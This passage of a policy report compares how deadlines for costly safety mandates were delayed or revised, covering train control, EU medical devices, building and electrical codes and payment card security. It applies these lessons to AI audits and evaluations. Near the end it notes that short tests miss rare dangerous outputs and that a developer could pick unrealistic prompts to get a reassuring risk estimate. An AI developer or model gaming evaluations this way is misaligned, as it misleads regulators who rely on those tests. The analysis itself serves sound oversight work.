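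The present values use a discount rate of 7% a year, which gives less weight to money spent or saved later. By the regulator's estimates, the system would cost about 22 times the value of its safety benefits. Adding the highest business benefit in a study the railroads cited still leaves costs at 11 times benefits. Resor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion mainly because they expected large business gains.

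The railroads therefore had a much stronger case on cost than most companies that object to a rule. Ellig, an economist at the Mercatus Center, criticised Congress for imposing the mandate without analysing the size of the problem or any alternatives. Because Congress had written the requirement into law, the Federal Railroad Administration could not drop it when the figures looked bad.

The agency could narrow the rule, however, and in 2012 it made it easier for railroads to exclude lines that would no longer carry passengers or the most poisonous cargoes. GAO reports that the agency expected this change to save $620 million over 20 years at the 7% discount rate, which is more than the forecast safety benefit of the whole system.

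#### The missed deadline

Most railroads were not ready by 2015. They had to develop much of the technology, obtain radio frequencies and make sure one company's locomotives could communicate with another company's track. Several warned they would stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals rather than break the law. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018.

A railroad could get up to two more years, but only if it had installed all the equipment, secured its radio frequencies, trained its staff and begun using or testing the system on part of its network. Only a handful of railroads had finished by the end of 2018, so most needed the extra time. In December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was running on all 57,536 miles of track where the law required it.

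People died in accidents of the kind the system prevents while the railroads were installing it:

- In May 2015 a passenger train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, and eight people died.
- In December 2017 a train derailed on a curve near DuPont, Washington, and three people died.
- In February 2018 a passenger train in Cayce, South Carolina, was sent onto a side track and hit a parked freight train. Two crew members died.

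The Philadelphia accident happened before the original deadline, so the extension can't have caused it. The other two happened afterwards. In Cayce, the signals were off because workers were installing equipment for positive train control, which suggests that a rushed or badly managed installation has risks of its own.

The regulator forecast that the system's safety benefits would be worth about $42 million a year, so a five-year delay would have forfeited roughly $210 million in benefits. That is small compared with the cost of installation, but the same reasoning would have supported repealing the mandate. An official who defends a delay with a cost-benefit calculation should explain why the calculation doesn't also count against the rule itself.

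The large freight railroads reported spending more than $10 billion on developing and installing the system, nearly twice the regulator's forecast for installation. The final network was also smaller than the forecast 69,000 miles, so the cost per mile was more than $170,000, compared with a forecast of $80,000. The $10 billion is the industry's own figure and is not adjusted for inflation, but even a generous adjustment would leave the regulator's forecast too low. The industry's forecast was closer in this case, whereas in the 1997 study industry had overestimated the cost of all 12 rules.

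Officials can check that a train stops when it should, but measuring how many lives the system saves will take longer because fatal accidents of this kind are rare. At the $6 million per life that the Department of Transportation used at the time, $42 million a year would equal seven deaths prevented, or fewer if that figure also includes injuries and damage. Normal variation from year to year could easily hide a change of that size.

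### The EU Medical Device Regulation

For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material its certifier had approved. The practice had become public by late 2011. The implants harmed thousands of women. Some metal hip joints and surgical meshes had also proved unsafe. The EU responded in 2017 with a Medical Device Regulation that requires stronger clinical evidence and closer supervision of notified bodies, which certify medium- and high-risk devices. A companion regulation covers diagnostic tests.

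The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) treats the original forecasts with caution because they date from 2012 and legislators changed the proposal considerably before adopting it. This makes it hard to say whether the rules cost more than expected, though they clearly took longer to apply.

The main problem was certification capacity. According to Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up*, the Regulation did not exempt devices already on the market, so manufacturers had to have old products certified again. There were too few notified bodies to do this on time, and the guidance was unclear. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, complained in its statement *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe’s complex Medical Devices* (2025) of certification bottlenecks, fewer products for patients and "unsustainable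 pressure" on small firms.

Governments largely agree with this account. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report for health ministers, confirms that shortages appeared and manufacturers withdrew critical devices. The Commission found that devices for small groups of patients were most at risk. Manufacturers have to recover the fixed cost of certifying these devices from few sales and may earn more by leaving the market. Patients who can't get a device also get no safety benefit from its certification.

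#### Extensions with conditions

The EU first delayed the Regulation by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. Older devices could stay on sale under their existing certificates until May 2024 at the latest. In 2023, the EU moved that deadline to December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones. It also extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests twice, and the last deadline is now December 2029.

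Under the 2023 extension, a manufacturer could keep selling an older device only if it set up a quality management system that met the new rules and applied to a notified body by May 2024, then signed a contract with one by September 2024. The manufacturer also could not significantly change the device's design or purpose.

By October 2025 the EU had 51 notified bodies for medical devices, with 12 more applications pending, and the Commission judged that certification capacity had returned to its level under the old rules. But other problems remained. Officials had published more than 100 guidance documents, yet only about 40% of respondents to a public consultation thought they made the law clearer. One voluntary procedure for deciding whether a product counts as a medical device took an average of 347 days.

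#### Measured cost and effect on safety

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) calls compliance costs disproportionate and finds that they fall hardest on small firms and makers of niche devices. It also warns that gaps in the data limit any comparison of costs with benefits. EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025) gives the Commission's estimate that simplifying both regulations would save €3.3 billion a year, or about 2% of Europe's €170 billion medical device market. Administrative costs account for €2.4 billion of those savings. The estimate doesn't measure the regulations' total cost.

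No major safety scandal has occurred since the new rules began. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because many older devices remain on sale under the old certificates and the problems with the French implants took years to emerge. The Commission also lacks good data from before 2017 for comparison. Fewer than 20% of respondents to its consultation thought the rules contributed significantly to trust in the system, although people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

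#### The proposed revision

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a permanent revision. Mondaq's *EU Commission Proposes Much Anticipated MDR And IVDR Revision* lists the main changes. Certificates would generally no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would review devices periodically instead. Manufacturers of high-risk devices would update their safety reports less often, and some software would move to a lower risk class with less outside checking.

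The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the main features of the law unchanged, and critics can fairly object to this. The centre-left S&D Group in the European Parliament had earlier resisted calls to abolish recertification without a proper assessment. Several governments also told the Council they worried about the combined effect of the simplifications on safety. Others feared that lower fees for small manufacturers could put notified bodies, some of which are also small firms, in financial difficulty.

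The revision is not yet law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which it can negotiate with the Council. The committee wants to halve the fees that the smallest firms pay to certify devices for children and rare diseases.

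The committee also wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the device rules, and to have the Commission write AI rules specifically for medical devices. The industry may therefore get much of what it failed to get from the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act.

### Why some delays ended in adoption

| | Large US companies | Small US companies | US railroads | EU device makers |
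|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original deadline | 2004 | 2005 | 2015 | 2024 for older devices |
| Main change | Simpler audit standard in 2007 | Repeated delays | Delay to 2018, or 2020 with conditions | Delay to 2027 or 2028 with conditions |
| Cost evidence | Average fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million | Fees rise by a median of $219,000 when the exemption ends | Installation cost about twice the official forecast | Commission expects revision to save €3.3 billion a year |
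| Result by December 2026 | Complied | Exempt from attestation since 2010 | Finished in 2020 | Still in transition; law under revision |

The mandates differed most clearly in what companies had to do during the delay. A railroad that wanted two extra years had to install its equipment first, and a device maker had to sign up with a certifier. Small American companies had to prepare their managers' assessments but did not have to hire an auditor to attest to them. When the last extension ran out, most of them stood to save a full year's audit fees from an exemption and lose little.

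Companies also have less reason to oppose a mandate once they have spent money complying with it. By 2015 the railroads had invested billions of dollars in equipment that would have been worth much less if Congress had cancelled the mandate. A company that has complied may even prefer to keep the rule so that its competitors have to pay as well. A delay can give companies this interest in keeping the rule if its conditions require them to spend money on compliance, not just submit another plan.

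The mandates also differed in how easily lawmakers could exempt one group without affecting the rest. Congress could exempt companies below $75 million without affecting the audits of larger ones. A railroad without the braking system would have caused problems for others, because American trains often run on another company's track, though regulators still exempted some lines. Public attention also helped the braking mandate, because fatal train crashes reminded lawmakers why they had passed it, whereas an accounting error at a small company seldom makes the news.

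These explanations all fit the facts, and four outcomes are too few to show which matters most. The device rules also show that conditions don't guarantee success, since the EU is now weakening some of the requirements even though manufacturers had to apply for certificates. A larger sample could help. *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* links to several dozen studies gathered to inform AI standards, but does not draw conclusions from them.

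Congress may have been right to exempt small companies from attestation if it costs them proportionally more and catches only a third of the problems. The delay is open to criticism either way, because companies spent five years not knowing whether they would have to comply, and those that prepared early paid for work their competitors avoided.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

The AI Act's delay for high-risk systems looks more like the treatment of small American companies than the treatment of the railroads. Providers don't have to do anything in return for the extra time. The Commission's assumptions in the Digital Omnibus imply that Europe has about 7,400 makers of high-risk systems, many of them small, so lawmakers could later exempt the smaller ones. A further delay would be easier to defend if providers first had to show progress, such as a completed risk assessment or a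 working log.

The AI Act should avoid the rush that overwhelmed the notified bodies under the medical device rules, because most makers of hiring software and similar systems may assess themselves and Article 111 exempts most older systems. But those older systems go unchecked. An unchanged hiring system sold to private employers never loses its exemption, whereas older medical devices lose their protection on a fixed date.

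AI products change much faster than trains. The railroads took 12 years to install equipment they expected to use for decades. At the pace of Anthropic's Fable releases in 2026, the Act's 16-month delay is long enough for about six new versions. A hiring tool built on such a model will probably change enough to lose its exemption sooner than a hip implant would, unless its provider avoids updates to keep it. Fast change also means that a test chosen at the start of a long delay may be out of date by the end, which is one argument for revising standards regularly.

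The effects of AI rules will be harder to measure. Investigators could establish that automatic braking would have prevented the crash near DuPont, but a rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether biased software was responsible, and nobody keeps an agreed count of harms that an evaluation of a frontier model would have prevented. Without such a count, a delay can look harmless because its victims are hard to identify. Companies also can't prove that a test is useless if nobody agrees what it should achieve. Even in accounting, which has decades of experience and a public record of corrections, researchers disagree about how much attestation helps.

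Rules for frontier developers resemble the railroad case more closely in how few firms they cover. The braking mandate covered 41 railroads, and the regulator could follow each one's progress. A government could likewise agree on dates with each frontier developer for building secure access for auditors, running a trial audit and completing a full one. But with so few firms, a single developer's refusal or threat to leave carries more weight than one small company's complaint. There may also be too few qualified auditors even for a handful of developers.

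California's delay of the SB 53 audits had no such intermediate steps, and legislators dropped the audits before any developer had to prepare for them. States now considering audits could instead follow the example of Sarbanes-Oxley by starting with the largest developers, measuring what the first audits cost and find, and simplifying the standard before deciding whether to include smaller developers. The PCAOB revised its first standard after three years, which would probably be too long a wait for frontier AI.

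## Comparison with standards that are revised every few years

Sarbanes-Oxley, train control and the EU's device rules each depended on a legislature that could move the deadline. With many technical standards, by contrast, a standards body publishes a new edition every few years, and someone else, such as a state government or a business partner, decides whether and when to require it. AI standards will probably need frequent new editions too. American building codes and the payment card industry's security standard show what can happen between a new edition's publication and its use.

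### Sprinklers in new houses

The International Code Council, a private American body, publishes the International Residential Code, a model building code. In 2008 it voted to require fire sprinklers in all new townhouses and one- and two-family homes. Fine Homebuilding's *New Code Requirement for Fire Sprinklers* (2008) reported that the rule would appear in the 2009 edition and take effect in January 2011, but that each state would decide whether to adopt it.

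The Fire Protection Research Foundation's *Home Fire Sprinkler Cost Assessment* (2008) collected builders' costs for 30 house plans in ten communities. Sprinklers cost an average of $1.61 per square foot of protected space, or about $6,600 for a house of 4,118 square feet, the sample's average size. The cheapest system, at $0.38 per square foot, was in a California community that had required sprinklers for years. The most expensive, at $3.66, was in a Colorado house and used copper pipes, well water and antifreeze.

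A second study by the Foundation found a lower average of $1.35 per square foot in 51 homes, according to Contractor's *Cost of installing residential fire sprinklers averages $1.35 per square foot*. The fall fits the Foundation's view that competition lowers prices where sprinklers have been compulsory for several years, but the two studies covered different houses, which could explain part of the fall. The Foundation also has an interest in the subject, since its parent organisation writes the sprinkler standard and sponsored the 2008 study. A representative of the home builders' association sat on the panel that guided that study.

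The Long Island builders' group LIBI puts the cost at $20,000–30,000 per home, roughly four to five times what the 2013 average implies for a 4,118-square-foot house. Prices have risen since 2013, but LIBI's range is the builders' own estimate rather than a record of completed installations.

New York's builders also object that sprinklers would make houses less affordable, especially in rural and low-income areas. The National Association of Home Builders' *New York State Builders Association Challenges Proposed Fire Sprinkler Mandate* (2024) quotes their letter to the state's code council and adds that the cost of a single-family home in New York rose by more than 41% between 2019 and 2023. That rise happened without a general sprinkler rule, so it shows that buyers are under pressure but not how much sprinklers would add to the cost.

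Buyers recover little of the cost of sprinklers through insurance. In quotes the Foundation obtained for a sample house, sprinklers saved an average of $22 a year, so the savings would take 300 years to cover the cost of a $6,600 system. The case for a mandate therefore depends on the deaths, injuries and damage that sprinklers prevent.

The Foundation calls the life-safety benefit "well validated" and cites a 2007 government study that found sprinklers connected to the household plumbing were economical in three types of house. MTAS's *Value of Residential Sprinkler Systems*, from a Tennessee advisory service for local governments, quotes a success rate above 95%. That rate measures fire control across many kinds of building, so it doesn't show how many lives a sprinkler rule for new houses would save. The fairest comparison is between new houses with smoke alarms and sprinklers and new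 houses with smoke alarms alone, because comparing all houses would credit sprinklers with the benefits of newer wiring and alarms.

The number of deaths sprinklers must prevent to justify their cost depends on which cost estimate is used. At $6 million per life, the value used earlier for train control, a $5,600 system must prevent one death for every 1,070 houses if only lives saved are counted, and a $25,000 system must prevent one for every 240. Also counting injuries and property damage would lower both requirements.

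#### How states removed the rule

By July 2019, only California and Maryland had kept the full sprinkler requirement, according to NAHB's *Fire Sprinkler Mandates* (2019). Massachusetts required sprinklers only in houses larger than 14,400 square feet, and New York only in those with three storeys. The other 46 states had removed the rule for one- and two-family homes or never adopted a statewide code. In 26 of them, local governments could not require sprinklers either. For example, Alabama banned state and local sprinkler rules in 2010, and Hawaii banned county rules until June 2027.

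The National Fire Sprinkler Association, whose industry would gain from a mandate, complains in *Minimum Prescriptive Standards* that states gave no justification other than cost. Builders also argue that buyers should choose for themselves, and KCHBA's *New Data Available on Fire Sprinkler Mandates* says most buyers have decided that sprinklers aren't worth the expense. But a buyer has little reason to count the benefit to neighbours or to later owners of the house.

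A state that rejects a costly requirement may still adopt part of it many years later. In 2019, eight states kept the sprinkler requirement for townhouses, where a fire can spread through a shared wall, and two kept it for all new homes. New Jersey was not among the eight, but it has required sprinklers in new townhouses since February 2025 (McGrail, 2025).

KCHBA also explains why builders wanted the sprinkler rule moved to an appendix of the model code. When a state adopts the code, requirements in the main text apply unless the state deletes them, while those in an appendix apply only if the state adds them. The default favoured sprinklers, but organised opposition still defeated the requirement in most states.

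### Editions of the National Electrical Code

Sprinklers are an extreme case, and the National Electrical Code, which covers wiring and electrical safety, is a more typical example of delay. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a new edition every three years, but states adopt it at different times, and some leave the decision to local governments.

The table shows how many states used each edition. The figures come from IAEI Magazine (2017), a magazine for electrical inspectors; Eaton, which makes electrical equipment; and a count from Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC Adoption List*.

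| Edition | April 2017 | October 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | – | – | 9 |
| 2023 | – | 20 | 18 |
| 2020 | – | 19 | 14 |
| 2017 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2014 | 35 | – | – |
| 2011 | 6 | – | – |
| 2008 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The last column leaves out Washington, which moves to the 2026 edition on 31 December, and six states with no statewide edition. Indiana is the only state still on the 2008 edition, which it uses for commercial buildings; it uses the 2017 edition for houses.

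In April 2017, 36 states used the 2014 edition of the National Electrical Code or a newer one. In October 2025, at a similar point in a later cycle, only 20 used the 2023 edition. The counts come from different organisations and the dates don't match exactly, so they only suggest that states are taking longer to adopt new editions. States can also skip editions. Wisconsin went straight from the 2017 edition to the 2023 one in September 2026 (Morris, 2026, *Wisconsin Adopts 2023 National Electrical Code*).

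Even these figures overstate adoption, because a state can adopt an edition and delete parts of it. NAHB's *AFCI and GFCI Requirements by State* (2020) found that 25 of the 44 states with a statewide code had amended the rules for two devices that cut the power when they detect a fault. An AFCI responds to sparking that could start a fire, and a GFCI responds to leaking current that could electrocute someone.

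Jurisdictions sometimes delete requirements because of their cost. Nebraska adopted the 2023 National Electrical Code in 2024 without its expanded requirements for GFCIs and surge protection in houses. Omaha's city council voted to restore them, at an estimated $700–2,000 per house, but the mayor vetoed the measure because of its effect on housing costs. EC&M's *National Electrical Code 2023 Revision Costs Draw Debate* (2024) reports that an electricians' union representative cited 84 deaths from household appliances between 2011 and 2020 that adequate GFCI protection could have prevented. These deaths occurred nationwide, mostly in houses that a rule for new construction would not reach for decades, so the number overstates how many deaths the rule would prevent in its early years.

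Other deletions correct a fault in the standard. The 2020 edition required GFCIs that proved incompatible with some air-conditioning equipment. Georgia let local officials go back to the 2017 provisions, according to NAHB's *HBA of Georgia Secures Emergency Relief from 2020 Electrical Code* (2021). According to the Arkansas Department of Labor and Licensing's *The National Electrical Code*, Arkansas excluded the air-conditioning provision when it adopted the 2023 edition.

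The objections in Nebraska and Georgia came from the same industry, and NAHB supplied suggested amendments for both editions. A regulator can't tell whether an objection is sound from who makes it. Georgia's builders could point to equipment that did not work with the required device, which an engineer could check. Omaha had to decide whether extra safety was worth the price, which engineering tests can't settle.

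### The payment card standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, sets out how businesses must protect card data. Visa developed the first version in 2004, and a council formed by the card companies took it over in 2006. Version 3.2.1 had 12 main requirements, from encrypting card numbers to testing networks regularly.

The standard binds businesses mainly through contracts. Card companies require the banks that process payments to make merchants comply, and those banks write this requirement into their merchant agreements. A merchant that breaks the rules risks penalties and, in the worst case, losing the ability to accept cards. The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standard but does not enforce it, as its *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018) makes clear.

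#### The move to version 4.0

The council published version 4.0 on 31 March 2022, after almost four years of work, and businesses could keep using version 3.2.1 until March 2024. Data Protection Report's *PCI DSS v4.0* reports that 13 of the 64 new requirements applied immediately to anyone assessed under the new version. The other 51 were "best practice" until 31 March 2025, when they became compulsory.

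One of these later requirements makes online shops list and authorise the scripts that run on their payment pages. Criminals can tamper with these scripts to steal card details as customers type them. A shop that had never kept such a list needed time to find its scripts and set up monitoring for them.

The PCI Security Standards Council issued a limited revision, version 4.0.1, but its *Just Published* confirms that the 2025 date did not change. According to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*, some businesses were still moving to version 4.0 after the March 2024 deadline.

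Version 4.0 of the payment card security standard, PCI DSS, lets a business meet a requirement's objective by its own method, so a merchant with unusual equipment can ask an assessor to accept a different safeguard. By contrast, a state that deletes a rule from the electrical code doesn't have to replace it.

#### Compliance between annual assessments

Verizon, whose consulting arm assesses businesses against the standard, has published results for many years. The table shows what assessors found at interim checks, several months before the final annual assessment. A firm counts as fully compliant only if it has every applicable control in place.

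| Year | Firms fully compliant | Controls not in place |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Nearly all of these firms had passed an earlier assessment, so most had let at least one control lapse. Despite the low figure for 2023, firms still had more than 95% of controls in place on average. Full compliance is a strict measure because version 3.2.1 had 252 detailed control requirements. If each had an independent 99% chance of being in place, a firm would have only an 8% chance of meeting them all.

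The sample is also small and unrepresentative. It includes only firms whose assessors contributed reports, and Violino (2015) describes those in an early edition as large multinationals. Verizon's *State of compliance* lists 173 assessments for 2020 and does not claim that they represent all businesses. The percentages match 11 fully compliant firms out of 34 for 2022 and 9 out of 63 for 2023. The fall between those two years could be partly due to chance. The fall since 2020 is too large to be due to chance, although a change in which firms took part could explain some of it.

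Verizon suggests that the extra work of moving to version 4.0 contributed to the low result in 2023. This is plausible, but compliance fell between 2016 and 2019 without such a large revision.

Compliance also depends on the type of task. In 2023, 90.5% of firms fully met the requirement to encrypt card data sent over public networks, but only 47.6% fully met the one to test systems and networks regularly. Testing had the lowest compliance of any requirement in every year from 2014 to 2023. A firm can set up encryption once and leave it running, but somebody has to find time for each new test.

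Some evidence suggests that lapses in compliance matter. Verizon reported in 2017 that none of the firms whose card-data breaches it had investigated was fully compliant at the time of the breach. However, investigators search harder for faults after a breach, and many firms without a known breach also fail interim checks. The finding therefore doesn't show how many breaches full compliance would have prevented.

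### Patterns in adoption

Delay depends partly on how many authorities have to act. Arkansas's electrical rule excludes later editions, so the state has to give notice and hold a hearing each time it updates the code. The card companies, by contrast, could use one timetable for merchants everywhere. A law could avoid repeated decisions by requiring "the latest edition" of an AI standard, but a private standards body could then change companies' legal duties without a vote. As a compromise, each edition could take effect automatically after six months unless the regulator objects.

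A requirement is easiest for opponents to remove when it has its own price. A builder can quote a figure for sprinklers or ground-fault circuit interrupters, but the people these devices would save don't know in advance that they will need them. Outside audits of AI developers are similarly easy to separate from the rest of a law, and California dropped them from SB 53 while keeping the duty to publish a safety framework. Spreading a cost across many requirements might make it harder to remove, but it would also make it harder for lawmakers to judge whether the cost is justified.

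The card companies have a stronger reason to enforce their standard than state lawmakers have to require sprinklers. Stolen card data can lead to fraud losses and make customers distrust cards, and merchants need to accept cards to do business. State lawmakers hear from builders and buyers who would pay more for a house. These differences probably explain part of the gap in adoption, though two cases can't prove it. Even with strong enforcement, some controls lapsed between assessments.

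Contracts may work less well for frontier AI. A hospital can refuse to buy software from a start-up that doesn't follow the current standard, but few customers have that much power over the developer of a leading model. Large cloud companies and government buyers are more likely to have it.

Publicity is another way to enforce a standard. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) examined standards in five fields and highlighted the Financial Action Task Force, which uses public lists to press countries to act against illicit finance. The paper recommends that the G7 countries discuss an equivalent for AI.

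### Revising AI evaluations more often

Even a well-run revision can be too slow for AI. The last requirements of PCI DSS 4.0 became mandatory about seven years after work on the standard began. New workplace safety rules in the United States can take 10 to 12 years, according to Narayanan and colleagues. If Anthropic kept releasing versions of Fable at its 2026 pace, it would release more than 30 in seven years.

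Narayanan and colleagues warn that a standard tied to one AI architecture may not stay useful for long. They also draw a lesson from cybersecurity, where standards need small, regular updates as threats change. For AI, a law could set a lasting duty, such as testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and leave the choice of tests to a technical body that reviews them every few months. At each review, the body could replace only the tests that most new models pass easily or that researchers have found to give misleading results.

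Frequent revision means developers have to build or buy new tests, and results from different tests are hard to compare. If Verizon is right about the workload in 2023, changing a standard can also distract staff from keeping existing controls in place. Developers could run the old and new tests on one model to help with comparison, then use only the new test for the next model.

The payment standard's poor record on regular testing is especially relevant to AI, because a developer may change a model or its safeguards after passing an evaluation. Narayanan and colleagues recommend that American government agencies set up processes for retesting AI systems as they change. A rule could require a new evaluation on a fixed date and also after specified events, such as further training, access to new tools or weaker safeguards. A developer that rarely changes its model would then have less work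 to do than one that changes its model every month.

A regulator could also borrow the payment standard's flexibility by letting a developer that thinks a required test is poor propose another that measures the same danger. An independent expert should judge the replacement, since the developer has a reason to choose an easier one. This would deal with problems like Georgia's air conditioners without letting companies remove a requirement just because it costs money.

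### Voluntary schemes in aviation and nuclear power

Companies can also run safety schemes without waiting for a government to adopt a standard. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons from such schemes in aviation and nuclear power. They argue that voluntary initiatives can use AI developers' expertise and money to reduce risk. Their recommendations are for regulators and industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the large AI developers set up.

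American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It sends experienced staff to inspect its members' nuclear plants. Aviation reporting programmes encourage pilots to disclose their own mistakes by offering some protection from punishment. AI developers could similarly review each other's safeguards or share reports of near misses, which might cost less than a separate outside audit for every company.

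But AI differs from these industries in ways that make voluntary schemes harder to run:

- American nuclear plants gained little by keeping safety methods from one another, because many of their owners served separate regions. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a detailed safety report could reveal how a model works.
- Aircraft and reactors stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one accident can apply to many similar machines. A lesson about one AI model may not hold for its successor.
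- Harm from AI is harder to trace than a plane crash, so a shared database would miss many incidents.
- A nuclear plant can't be copied, but anyone can copy an openly released model and use it without joining an industry scheme.

Voluntary schemes in aviation and nuclear power work alongside regulators that can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor. A company has more reason to cooperate with its peers when the alternative is a government order. Most American states have no frontier AI law. In those that do, leaving a voluntary scheme is illegal only if it also breaches a legal duty or a promise in the developer's own safety framework.

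## Lowering the cost or moving it to someone else

A regulator can respond to a complaint about cost by making the work cheaper, subsidizing it, or exempting some products from it. A firm that saves €200,000 benefits equally in each case, but cheaper work saves money overall, while a subsidy only changes who pays and an exemption leaves some products unchecked.

The right remedy depends on what makes the rule expensive.

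| Source of the problem | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Firms can't tell how much work is enough | Clear standards and templates |
| Several authorities want the same evidence | Accepting one assessment everywhere |
| Several groups run the same test | Sharing results |
| Tests are long | Testing cheaply first |
| Paperwork takes many hours | Automation |
| Small firms can't carry a fixed cost | Size thresholds, lower fees, public funding |
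| Most of the benefit goes to other people | Levies, insurance, purchasing rules |

### Standards and templates

A template lists the questions a firm should answer, and a completed example shows how much detail is enough. On average, firms in the Commission's survey expected compliance to cost 34% more without technical standards. If they are right, having the standards saves about a quarter of what firms would otherwise spend (0.34 ÷ 1.34). Writing the standards mainly takes experts' time, and firms may face delays while they wait for them.

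Templates usually fail when firms fill them in without thinking about the product. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry, which had formal risk procedures but overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" before the Fukushima disaster. A good template therefore includes questions that only someone who has tested the product can answer, such as which tests it failed and what the firm changed as a result.

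### One assessment for several authorities

Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a similar audit. Under both, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit (for the Illinois rule, see Cooley, 2026). If Congress lets states keep their own laws, a developer could need both audits. Using one report for both would save the price of a second audit, which is $300,000 to $600,000 a year for a basic one, plus staff time.

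A California law, SB 813, sets up a state scheme for approving AI auditors (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It requires the state to accept, where practicable, audits that firms prepared for "substantially similar requirements". The same approach would help N26, the bank that estimated a 90% overlap between the AI Act's conformity assessment and existing banking rules.

A firm may choose the most lenient assessor, whose mistaken assessments would then be accepted everywhere. Authorities can limit this risk by agreeing on minimum requirements and rechecking a sample of assessments.

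Reuse also fails if each state develops its own criteria. The Business Software Alliance (2026) opposed SB 813 partly for this reason and wanted California to build on international standards. The concern is reasonable, although the law tells the state to align with existing standards where it can. OpenAI belongs to the alliance but called California's new auditing laws a step in the right direction, according to CIO Dive.

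### Sharing results

A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* proposes that they publish detailed results in a common format, so that the next group can start from them. If two groups would each have spent $9,500 to run PaperBench, sharing the results saves $9,500. Storing and formatting the results costs little by comparison.

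The EvalEval Coalition, which wrote the article, expects that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shrinking tests combined. This looks too optimistic for tests of agents, where using a result twice saves 50% and shrinking the test can save up to 70%. For benchmarks that involve training a model, reusing results is clearly better because shrinking the benchmark saves almost nothing.

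Sharing evaluation results can also spread mistakes. In the original version of one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Anyone who reused results from that version would have repeated the error. Outsiders should therefore rerun a random sample before relying on a developer's results, and check that they apply to the current version of the model.

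### Testing cheaply first

Researchers learn little from many benchmark questions because nearly every model gets them right or nearly every model gets them wrong. Removing these questions can save a lot of money without changing model rankings much.

| Type of benchmark | How much smaller it can get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static (fixed questions) | 100–200 times | A general-knowledge test went from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2% |
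| Agents | 2–3.5 times | Testers keep only tasks of medium difficulty |
| Training a model as part of the test | About 1 time (no saving) | – |

The figure for agents comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which examined eight benchmarks. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44–70% of tasks. On the six benchmarks with usable price data, the typical cost of testing one agent would fall from about $720 to $280. The method first needs full results from at least five to ten agents.

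When the test included agents built on unfamiliar software, the best selection methods still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, but they predicted the agents' actual scores much less accurately. Ndzomga advises against using the method to measure what an agent can do in absolute terms, which a safety threshold requires.

#### Why a correct ranking can miss a rare danger

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 5,000, a test with 14,000 questions has a 94% chance of catching at least one such answer, while a test with 100 questions has a 2% chance. The short test can still rank models correctly by average score, because such rare answers hardly change the average.

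The filter for agents creates another blind spot because it removes any task that fewer than 30% of earlier agents could do. If one of those tasks is a difficult step in making a weapon, testers would never give it to the first model able to complete it.

Asking each question only once also misses harmful answers, because a model's answers vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. A small test can even rank models wrongly, since Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers took few answers per request but less safe after 1,000.

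Angell and colleagues found a way to measure rare behaviour with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly testing the original model. They altered signals inside the model to create a less safe copy, collected the copy's answers, and corrected for how much more likely the copy was to give them. For example, if a tenth of the copy's answers are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

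Other methods extrapolate or search for extreme cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict risks for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and finds that the estimate depends heavily on the testers' prompts. A developer could therefore get a reassuring estimate by choosing unrealistic prompts.

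Cheap tests are still useful for deciding where to look first:

*Average cost per model = cheap test + (share of models sent on × full test)*

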